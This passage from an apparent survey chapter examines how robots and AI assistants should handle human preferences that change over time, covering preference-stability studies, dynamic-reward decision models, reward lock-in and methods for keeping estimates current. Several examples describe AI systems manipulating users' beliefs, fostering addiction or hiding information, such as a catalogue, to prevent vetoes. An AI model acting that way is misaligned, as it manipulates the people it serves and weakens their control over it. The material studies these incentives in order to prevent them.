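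Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers, because people took longer over them than over their usual ones on all three controversial pairs (for example, 13.7 seconds against 9.1). People were also least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the noisily rational model predicts for a person with a fixed θ. Even with a fixed θ, someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time. A robot that asked twice, a year apart, could easily mistake this for a change of mind.

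Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session. With one standard method, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73–75%. For simulated people who followed a fixed rule, two models of the same person agreed on 88–89%. The researchers take the lower agreement among real people as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so ordinary noise could explain some or all of the difference. The decline over time that Keswani and colleagues found is better evidence, though the effect is small.

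### Evidence over months and years

A robot may act alone for much longer than two weeks. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, use surveys that put the same questions to the same people over several years, and compare two explanations of why answers differ. In one, each person has a fixed disposition U, and their answers fluctuate around it:

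answerₜ = α + U + noiseₜ

In the other, whatever moved a person's last answer carries over into the next:

answerₜ = α + ρ · answerₜ₋₁ + noiseₜ

If dispositions are fixed, any two rounds of the survey resemble each other equally. If changes persist, neighbouring rounds are more alike than distant ones. For example, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring rounds implies 0.8 between the first and third rounds under fixed dispositions, but only 0.8² = 0.64 under lasting change. The method needs at least three rounds, because two rounds give a single correlation that fits either explanation. (In their full analysis, the lasting-change model can also include fixed dispositions.)

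Vaisey and Kiley applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of US adults three times each, about two years apart. Most questions went to all three groups, which gave 536 sets of answers. Fixed dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Opinions on social trust, gender and civil liberties were the most settled. Lasting change was most common in behaviour, such as going to church (50% of the sets) or socialising in places like bars (41%).

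Researchers conclude that when someone changes an answer, the default assumption should be that the change won't last. This is useful advice for a robot that hears one surprising answer, but it is based on studies of whole populations. The method can't show how many people changed, and it can miss a few who changed permanently. A household robot might also deal more with habits than opinions, and habits were less settled.

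Four years may be too short to detect lasting change in any case. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), researchers using short-running surveys have concluded that lasting change is rare after people's early years, but evidence from longer-running surveys increasingly shows change after major life transitions. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which draws on 11 years of data, found that people who joined before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values, and that their values then seemed to stabilise. An expiry date that suits a customer of 70 may therefore be too late for one of 30.

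Preferences appear much less stable in studies of seriously ill patients, but the share who change depends on how often researchers ask. Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients, counting anyone who changed even once. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences for care. If every patient had a fixed preference between two options but a 10% chance of choosing the other one at each assessment, 18% would appear to change over two assessments and 52% over seven.

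The better-quality studies partly fit this explanation. The share of patients whose preferences changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If preferences drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change, though with only 15 studies the analysis could have missed this. Some of the fluctuation was meaningful, since several studies linked it to patients' health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis.

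Another long study seems to contradict the review. van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed Dutch people who had written down their wishes for the end of life. Over six years, they regularly asked those who had recently been through a major event, such as a change in health or a death in the family, whether it had changed their preferences. Each time, about 97–98% said their preferences were the same or stronger. But the study relied on people to notice their own changes instead of comparing their answers over time, and people who have written down their wishes may be unusually sure of them. Even so, in the larger of the study's two groups, 6–10% of those who had been through such an event revised their documents or added new ones in each 18-month period.

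Some of a person's preferences are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. 61% gave a stable rating of how important it was to extend their life, while 86% did so for being comfortable. A care robot would need to check the preference about extending life more often, and again after any hospital stay, even if it had checked recently.

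## Which preferences to serve after they have changed

New data can reveal that θ has changed without determining which preferences the robot should serve. In the office, if the human used to want staples and now wants paperclips, it seems obvious that the robot should make paperclips. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier and current preferences are both clear, and more data about either would not determine which request the assistant should follow.

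The assistant could also cause Alice's preferences to change. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

### Decisions when the reward can change

To model such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), θ can change at every step, just as the state can. The transition probabilities cover both:

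T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The robot's action aₜ can change the person as well as the world. Here θ includes anything in the person's mind that affects how they rate an action, such as beliefs and moods, because reward-learning methods rarely separate these from preferences.

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can assign a reward to any step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. For example, a sober person can have firm views about how they should be treated when drunk. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest total reward when R_θ assigns the reward at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to hold.

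In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural views whenever the system does nothing. The value of each action depends on which Bob rates it:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Never showing Bob the theories, even when he believes them, is the best policy by natural Bob's ratings, whereas always showing them is best by influenced Bob's. The example is normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of ratings.

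Making θ part of the state and writing a single reward function for the enlarged state does not avoid the problem, because whoever writes that function still has to decide which Bob's rating to use at each step.

### Serving the preferences of each moment

One natural choice is to let the person living through each moment rate it. The system then maximises the real-time reward:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

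Suppose Bob starts with his natural views. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because Bob still rates it by those views, but each later one gives 100. Over n steps, showing him one at every step gives a total of 100(n − 1) − 100, and doing nothing gives 10n. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influencing Bob is better over three, by 100 to 30, and the advantage grows with each further step. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

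Adding up the numbers assumes that 100 points mean the same to influenced Bob as to natural Bob. A defender of this objective needs that assumption to argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off. Carroll and colleagues show how much the assumption matters. Suppose a person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and at 25 and 20 after it. Doing nothing is rated 5 points higher both before and after the change. Yet a system that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last, because even the worse option gets a rating of 20 once they have changed.

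### Reward lock-in

The system could instead use the person's initial preferences, θ₀, to rate every step:

Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This protects Bob if he starts with his natural views, because the system then earns 10 per step for doing nothing and loses 100 for influencing him. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system earns the most by showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his natural views, it would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again.

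This is reward lock-in, a robot's incentive to hold a person to the preferences they had when it learned the reward. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system, even if the system doesn't pursue that change. In Bob's case the change is a side effect, since the theories earn 100 whatever he believes at the time.

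A robot that learns a reward function once and then optimises it can end up serving the person's initial preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning does this if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person's preferences. The apprenticeship game has the same structure, because the robot judges everything it does in deployment by what it learned about θ in the learning phase.

An outdated estimate doesn't always lead to lock-in. An office robot that keeps making staples for someone who now wants paperclips has no reason to influence them if their opinion doesn't affect its output. It does have a reason if the human can veto the staples and get the mixed batch instead. Suppose the robot learned that θ was 0.2, so that it values the staples at 72 and the mixed batch at 50. If θ rises to 0.6, the human will veto the staples, and by the robot's calculation each batch will be worth 22 less.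 The robot would gain by preventing the change in θ, for example by hiding a catalogue of new paperclips. A robot that assumed θ was fixed wouldn't foresee the change, but one that learned by trial and error could discover that hiding catalogues makes vetoes rarer.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a cooking game where a person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. The person starts out caring only about delivering soups and the team's score. A robot that serves this initial preference would stop the person from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the score, because the person might start to enjoy working with onions.

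Retraining the robot regularly may not help. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developers that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the new reward function will be the same as the old one.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and finds he hates it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would keep encouraging him, although he now rates every step at −10.

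### Eight objectives

The table compares all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | Where it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | changes that raise later ratings | no built-in caution |
| Final reward | the person at the end, for every step | changes that make the person approve of what happened | no built-in caution |
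| Initial reward | the person at the start, for every step | lock-in, and changes that serve the initial θ | where a change would help the person |
| Natural shifts reward | the person as they would have been at each step without the system | changes that serve those preferences | where the person could develop better with help |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, if the system leaves the development of θ unaltered | none | wherever acting would change the person |
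| Myopic reward | the person now, for one step only | changes that pay off at once | where a benefit takes several steps |
| Privileged reward | one θ that developers choose | changes that serve the chosen θ | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | every θ the person could come to hold | only changes that leave no θ worse off than inaction | where every other policy is worse than inaction for some θ |

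Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even with only one step, a system maximizing final reward should show Bob a conspiracy theory, because afterwards he will rate that step at 100, compared with only 10 if the system does nothing.

The case for the cautious objectives is weaker in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's system to leave him alone. If those people are right, no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

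Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives in the table that leave both Bob and the poet alone without requiring developers to choose a θ, but they also leave Diana on the couch. Privileged reward can handle all three cases well only if developers already know whose preferences should count in each.

ParetoUD comes closest to a general rule for good influence. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy π to be at least as good as inaction for every θ:

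V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ)

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some θ without being worse for another. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is best but agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

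Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing. The rule does recommend acting whenever some policy is better than inaction for every θ, as in Taylor's case. But the more ways a person could change, the less likely such a policy is to exist.

The result also depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose θ in the office could be 0.2 or 0.6, and the robot has to choose one batch. If inaction means making nothing, all three batches pass and each is Pareto efficient, so the rule doesn't determine which to make. If inaction means continuing to make the mixed batch, worth 50, only the mixed batch passes, because staples would be worth 36 at θ = 0.6 and paperclips 18 at θ = 0.2.

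### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's system starts to gain from influence only at the third step, so developers might try to prevent that influence by making the system plan fewer steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards, has three separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives the system more time to make up for the reward it initially loses by influencing the person. One theorem about real-time reward covers finite problems without randomness, in which the person has two possible θ and the system can change the person permanently. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the initial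 loss is fixed and the gain keeps accumulating.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can account for the harm that its influence does later. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust in the recommendations, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to make its users addicted.

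These effects can combine. In one constructed example, a system with a horizon of one step can't influence the person. With two to five steps it can, but doing so isn't optimal. Influence is optimal with six to fifteen steps, but not with sixteen or more, because the reward from the new preferences declines over time. So no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If developers keep retraining it on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices converge on those of a system that plans the whole session.

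### Which changes should count

Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should ignore changes in preference that come only from tiredness or inattention. Other changes come from new information, and a system can allow for these by serving what the person would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this is only a partial solution, because informed preferences can also change through drift, by choice or after an experience that transforms the person.

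When a person's preferences change, a robot could defer to the person as they are now. This respects their autonomy and resembles Parfit's present-aim theory, under which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. At each time t, the robot would use the current θₜ to rate the whole future, and would plan again whenever θ changed. Unlike a robot that maximises real-time reward, it would gain nothing by giving Bob new preferences that score badly under his present ones. It would still encourage the would-be poet, but would stop once he came to hate poetry.

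Deferring to the present person doesn't help Alice keep her resolution, and it leaves Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the related problem of people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A supporter of deferring can reply that overruling such people is paternalistic, and that Diana may have a right to stay on the couch. A robot also can't defer to the present person without new evidence of what they want.

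Alice's case supports honouring earlier commitments. She expected to want fast food later and asked the assistant to refuse, so her later request is exactly what she was guarding against. Economists have studied such cases since the 1950s, when Robert Strotz described how people commit in advance to plans they expect to be tempted to abandon. But always giving priority to earlier preferences would lock people into preferences they would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns, and then encourages those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

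The assistant could honour only explicit commitments about particular later requests, rather than everything the person once preferred. It would then follow Alice's instruction but not Charlie's old opinions. But Alice might recover and have a good reason to change her mind, so the assistant would need some way to release her from the commitment, such as an end date or a waiting period.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person values at different times. If the human in the office used to have θ = 0.2 and now has θ = 0.6, equal weights average to 0.4, and the robot makes 90 staples. It would switch to the mixed batch if the new preferences had more than about 61% of the weight, and to paperclips above about 89%. A robot that was unsure which θ is correct would do the same calculation, but here the robot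 can't learn the weights from evidence, because both values are correct for their own time. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing new weights at every decision may lead to inconsistent plans.

### Changes that the person would endorse

Another approach is to ask whether the person approves of the change itself. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Diana's nudge passes this test, but so do Bob's conspiracy theories. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval used to justify it, and proposed requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to policies with many steps.

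If both judgements reflect only what the person wants at the time, the stricter condition rules out Diana's nudge as well as Bob's theories. But Pettigrew asks for people's overall judgement, which can give weight to what they value at other times. Diana might not feel like exercising but still agree overall that the trainer should nudge her. Natural Bob would presumably not agree to become a conspiracy theorist. The two cases then differ, but only because developers have learned more about Diana and Bob than how they rate each action.

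*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for research on people's views about preference change, including their preferences about how their own preferences change, and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. A DR-MDP can represent such views only indirectly, because its reward functions rate actions and states rather than the change from one θ to another.

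Kanwal and Tran propose to turn such requirements into limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. One limit applies to conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D(θₜ) measures that conflict at time t, the system must keep its discounted total below a tolerance ε:

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ) ≤ ε

A second limit restricts how dissatisfied the person can be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. By itself, this limit has the same weakness as Paul and Sunstein's test, because Bob would be satisfied after being influenced. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and a requirement that changes in values have a sound basis in knowledge. That requirement could distinguish Bob from Diana if his new preferences depend on false beliefs and hers don't. To apply it, a system would have to model beliefs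 separately from preferences, and its developers would have to decide which beliefs are false.

Developers of a robot that will act alone have to settle these questions before deployment. During the learning phase, they could ask the person which future changes the robot should follow. Alice could say that the assistant should refuse fast food for three months and then do whatever she asks. But this lets the person decide in advance which of their later preferences count, when they may already be under an influence they would later reject. If the developers asked Bob while he was a conspiracy theorist, he might tell the robot to ignore any later change of mind.

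## How a deployed robot can keep its estimate current

Even a robot that hears nothing from the person can allow for change, by becoming less sure of θ as time passes. Suppose a person always has one of two preferences and switches between them with probability 0.02 in each period. If the robot gives the preference it learned a probability of q, then one period later that probability is

q′ = 0.98q + 0.02(1 − q)

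The first term covers a person who had this preference and kept it, and the second covers a person who had the other one and switched. After t periods without evidence,

qₜ = ½ + (q₀ − ½) × 0.96ᵗ

Without new evidence, a robot that was 99% sure at the end of the learning phase is about 72% sure after 20 periods, and its confidence eventually falls to 50%. When new evidence arrives, the robot applies Bayes' rule to this less certain belief.

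### What a widening belief does to deference

Suppose that an action is worth 10 if the preference is unchanged and −30 if it has flipped. The formulas from the off-switch game then give:

| Periods without evidence | Confidence | Value of acting alone | Gain from letting a reliable human decide | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9.6 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 5 | 90% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 25% |
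| 10 | 83% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 39% |
| 20 | 72% | −1.3 | 7.2 | 46% |
| 50 | 56% | −7.5 | 5.6 | 30% |

At the start, the robot would ignore a human who was wrong more than 3% of the time. From the 17th period on, it should no longer act alone. The gain from deferring then declines slowly towards 5, because the human becomes less likely to approve the action.

A widening belief also makes an outdated estimate much easier to correct. The office robot that had heard "staples" twelve times, and assumed that θ could not change, needed thirteen objections a year later to switch to paperclips. If it instead allows a 2% chance each month that θ has switched between 0.2 and 0.6, it is only 81% sure of θ = 0.2 after a year. One objection lowers this to 18%, and the robot makes the mixed batch. After a second objection the next month, it makes paperclips. A hundred consistent answers in the learning phase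 would give the same result, because a month after the last answer the odds on θ = 0.2 can't be higher than 49 to 1.

This partly answers the argument about fully updated deference, which assumes that the robot eventually runs out of things to learn. If θ keeps changing, the robot always has more to learn. But it might still prefer to watch the human and decide for itself, and widening its belief doesn't help if the new θ is a value missing from its model.

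### When to ask again

Suppose now that θ in the office is either 0.2 or 0.8, with the same 2% chance of switching each month, and that the human can reliably say which. The right single-item batch is worth 72 and the wrong one 18, so a mistake loses 54. In the k-th month after an answer, the robot's expected regret is

ℓ(k) = 54 × (1 − 0.96ᵏ)/2

which is 0 at first, then 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.0. If a question costs c and the robot asks every n months, its average loss per month is

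[c + ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(n − 1)] / n

Waiting another month lowers this average as long as the next batch's expected regret, ℓ(n), is below it. The robot should therefore ask again as soon as ℓ(n) exceeds the average monthly loss since the last question, including that question's cost, c. If c is 12, the average falls to 4.5 after five months. The next batch's expected regret is 5.0, so the robot asks.

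A robot that asked only when the answer's benefit to the next batch was enough to justify the question would wait 15 months and lose 7.2 a month on average. It would ignore the answer's benefit to later batches.

When changes are rare, a simple formula gives nearly the same interval:

n ≈ √(2c / (L × f))

where L is the loss from a mistake and f is the chance of a change each month. In the example this gives 4.7 months. If preferences change four times as often, the robot should ask twice as often. Developers rarely know f exactly, but an error in it does limited harm. With an estimate four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, which raises the average loss by only about a quarter.

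A developer who wants assurance may need the robot to ask sooner. By the third month, the chance that θ has changed is 5.8%, so the 95% quantile of the robot's regret jumps from 0 to 54. The robot would then fail any test that caps this quantile below 54, two months before it would ask under the economic rule.

In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study a robot that decides when to ask while it works through a list of tasks. For each task, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the human to teach it a new one, ask about a preference, or leave the task to the human. Its planner, COIL, treats this as a facility location problem, like deciding which warehouses to open to serve a set of shops. Learning a skill is like opening a warehouse because it takes effort once, and the robot can then use the skill for many similar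 tasks.

To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL plans the remaining tasks once for each possible answer and averages the costs of those plans. It asks if this average plus the cost of the question is no higher than the cost of its current plan. Unlike the rule that led to the 15-month wait, this comparison includes how much the answer would help with later tasks.

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a planner that asks whenever its confidence about a preference falls below a threshold. In a simulated grid with 15 objects to deliver, where teaching was assigned a slightly higher cost than having the human do the task, COIL asked about 4.1 preferences on average and the other planner 6.9. COIL's average total cost was 840, compared with 893 for the other planner. On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL asked 1.5 times per run and the other planner 14 times, with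 total costs of 870 and 1,075 respectively. The conveyor belt figures cover four runs and exclude a fifth in which the robot failed to learn a skill. Much of the difference arose because the other planner asked how to handle objects that it then left to the human.

COIL assumes that preferences never change and that the robot knows the list of tasks in advance. If the robot's belief instead widened over time, the same comparison would lead it to repeat old questions, and an answer would be less useful for tasks further in the future.

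### Giving recent choices more weight

A robot that has a record of dated choices can also reduce the influence of old ones without modelling how θ changes. It raises the likelihood of each choice to a power that shrinks with the choice's age:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(choiceᵢ | θ)^(w^ageᵢ)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. With w = 0.9 per month, a choice made a year ago counts 28% as much as a new one. At w = 1, the robot weighs all choices equally, as it does when θ is fixed.

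For the office robot with 12 old answers, this weighting reduces the number of objections needed to stop it making staples from 13 to 4. With 100 old answers, the robot would still need 14 objections, whereas the robot with a widening belief changed course after one. The weighting reduces the influence of a large body of old evidence but doesn't cap it.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies this weighting to language models. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The modified version multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by a weight that falls exponentially with the pair's age.

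The weighted method was tested on the model Llama 2 with artificial changes in preference over 100 time steps. In one test, the preferences moved gradually from survey answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for standard DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, made little difference. In other tests, the preferences switched suddenly from one automatic scoring model to another. The weighted method beat standard methods by as much as 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences. When preferences stayed the same, it did as well as standard DPO.

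Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret for a simplified class of models. If the total change in θ is fixed, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. Standard methods need about four times as much when preferences are stable. The proof sets the weight at

w = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is a limit on the total change in θ, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. Developers would need to know B, which is hard to measure, although in a small synthetic test the final accuracy was about the same for any w between 0.5 and 0.9.

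The method corrects for changes that happened during data collection. Son and colleagues then deploy a fixed model, which becomes outdated like any other unless someone retrains it.

### Detecting a change from surprising behaviour

A robot can keep old evidence until the person does something that the evidence doesn't explain, rather than discount it all the time. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a robot that helps someone cook. The robot has a list of recipes and ways to make them, but the person never says which recipe they have chosen.

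The robot keeps several candidate sets of past actions that might belong to the current recipe. After each new action, it checks whether any of these sets still fits a recipe. If someone making a salad reaches for chocolate and nothing fits any more, the robot concludes that they have changed their mind. It then:

1. ranks the person's past actions by how many recipes use them
2. drops the most specialised actions until the rest, together with the newest action, fit a single recipe
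3. repeats this to collect several plausible sets
4. plans a few steps ahead for each set and picks the action with the best total score

This lets the robot keep evidence that still applies. Chopped vegetables may be just as useful for a stew as for a salad, so the robot shouldn't discard its observation that the person chopped them.

Actions score higher when they help with many of the remaining recipes. Since nobody can repeat an action in this setup, the person is left with the more specialised steps, which reveal what they are making. In tests with up to 30 recipes, the method identified the new recipe faster than three alternatives, one of which also allowed for changing goals, and it reduced task completion time.

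The robot can't detect a change while the person's actions still fit the old recipe. It also relies on a complete list of goals and can't treat an odd action as a slip. People in the office make mistakes, so a single surprise there doesn't prove that anything has changed. Suppose the human reviews every batch and gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. If the robot reacts to a single objection, it has a false alarm every 20 months on average. If it waits for two in a row, it has one every 420 months on average and still detects a real change after an average of 2.2 months. With an error rate of 14%, about as high as for the controversial kidney choices, waiting for two objections would produce a false alarm every 58 months on average.

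### People who are still learning

A robot that treats every surprise as a change in θ will misread someone who is still finding out what they like. If it always provides the most requested option, it can keep such a person on a familiar option forever. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* proves that the robot can avoid this by providing each of the other options on a fixed schedule, less and less often over time, and the most requested option the rest of the time. The person then sees enough of every option to learn its value, and the share of rounds spent on worse options falls to zero. This works for anyone who is more likely to request the option with the best average so far than any other option.

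A person who learns poorly alone can be easier for a robot to help than one who learns well. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one never settles on the best option alone. But a robot can infer from each of this person's requests exactly whether the last result was good, and use that to learn which option is best. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without a robot.

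The simulations also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no robot:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes an expert who makes random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
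| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot made things worse in every case but one when it assumed the person was an expert. It didn't need exactly the right model to help, though. It helped all four imperfect learners when it assumed they used the strategy in the top row. (The near-optimal learner did worse even with the right model because the robot's training was only approximate.) All the people were simulated, so the results don't show which model fits real people.

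Giles and Chan give a method for inferring θ from such a person when the task has many steps. The robot simulates one learner for each possible θ. After each demonstration, it calculates how likely each simulated learner was to act that way and updates its belief. It then gives each learner the rewards that the demonstration would have earned under that learner's θ, so that the learner's behaviour changes before the next comparison. In one test environment, an experienced person would have behaved identically under all four possible reward functions, but the robot became almost certain of the right one within 500 demonstrations from a fairly rational person who was still learning.

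Both methods need a model of how people learn. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) proposes learning that model from data, including how people change their preferences and goals.

### A new signal in every round

If the human acts in every round, the robot can respond to the current θ without remembering old ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a many-round game of this kind, called an online assistance game. In the office, the human would make two items every month before the robot made its batch, and the robot would have to learn which response to each choice earned the most.

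The measure of success is

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward actually earned)

summed over T rounds. A fixed pair of policies can still respond to a changing θ, because the human's policy assigns an action to each θ and the robot's policy assigns a response to each action. Only the meaning of the human's actions stays fixed.

Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The human's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from all past values of θ and follows the human's policy, changing the pair as rarely as possible. The robot runs a separate learning process for each human action, using a method that adapts quickly when the best response changes. Because the human's algorithm seldom changes the pair, the robot has time to adapt.

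Agreeing in advance on a code for robot policies reduces the growth of regret to √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors, because the robot no longer must discover each new policy by trial and error. At 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, although the actual regret also depends on the number of possible actions.

The guarantee holds only if the sequence of θ is fixed before the game starts. To show why, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game in which the robot earns 1 for naming the current θ and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten possible θ and the human has nine signals. In any sequence, at least one θ appears in no more than a tenth of the rounds. A fixed pair of policies could give each of the other nine its own signal and earn an average of at least 0.9 per round.

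θ can also depend on what the players have done so far. While learning, they choose their policies independently, given that history. If the robot names each of nine θ correctly more than half the time, then each of the nine signals must usually make it name a different one of them. No signal is left for the tenth θ, so the robot names that one correctly at most half the time. An opponent who knows the history can therefore always pick a θ that limits the expected reward to 0.5. Even 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57, so regret grows by at least about 0.07 in every round, and the average regret per round never approaches zero.

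This is a worst case, and people don't usually change their minds to defeat a robot. But it means the guarantee doesn't cover someone like Bob, whose views depend on what the system showed him. Regret is also harder to interpret in his case, because it measures performance against another pair of policies on the same sequence of θ, when a different policy would have led to a different sequence.

The human also has to act in every round and follow a complicated algorithm, so the method doesn't suit a robot that works unsupervised.

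### The costs of staying current

All of these methods except the widening belief need new evidence, and collecting it takes people's time. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a robot learns much less from a comparison between two of its motions than from a full demonstration, so he has the robot choose the comparisons it expects to learn most from. A deployed robot usually only has to detect a change, so a short question about whether an old preference still holds may be enough.

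A robot that responds quickly to change will also respond to mistakes. After a silent year, a single objection was enough to make the office robot with a widening belief change its batch. About 18% of such objections would be mistakes by a human whose θ was still 0.2, and in those cases the mixed batch would be worth 22 less than staples. The robot could reduce this risk by asking the human to confirm. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth about 7 units for the next batch alone, so a quick question would probably be worthwhile. Recency weighting has a similar problem. If the robot sees one choice a month and w is 0.9, its estimate is never more precise than an equal-weight average of about 19 choices, even if θ has been stable for decades.

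Updating also means the robot may no longer follow the policy its developers tested. They can limit this risk by testing several policies in advance and having the robot use new evidence only to choose among them. The office robot needs only three policies, one for each batch. A belief that widens without new evidence doesn't cause this problem, because the developers can work out the robot's whole schedule before release. In the example where θ is 0.2 or 0.8, a robot that learned 0.2 and then received no new evidence would make staples for three and a half years and then switch to the mixed batch.

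Finally, a robot that tries to stay current may influence the person. The cooking robot influences only which steps the person does next, but a robot that plans further ahead could have a reason to influence θ itself. In the example where each question loses the robot 12 units, changes in θ lose it about 4.5 units a month through questions and mistakes. A robot that could stop the human from changing would avoid that entire loss, which gives it another incentive for reward lock-in. Developers can remove this incentive by estimating the rate of change from people who don't have the robot and making the planner treat that rate as unaffected by its actions. The robot may still change people by accident, and its estimate of how often they change would then be wrong.

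## Learning and release in language models trained on human feedback

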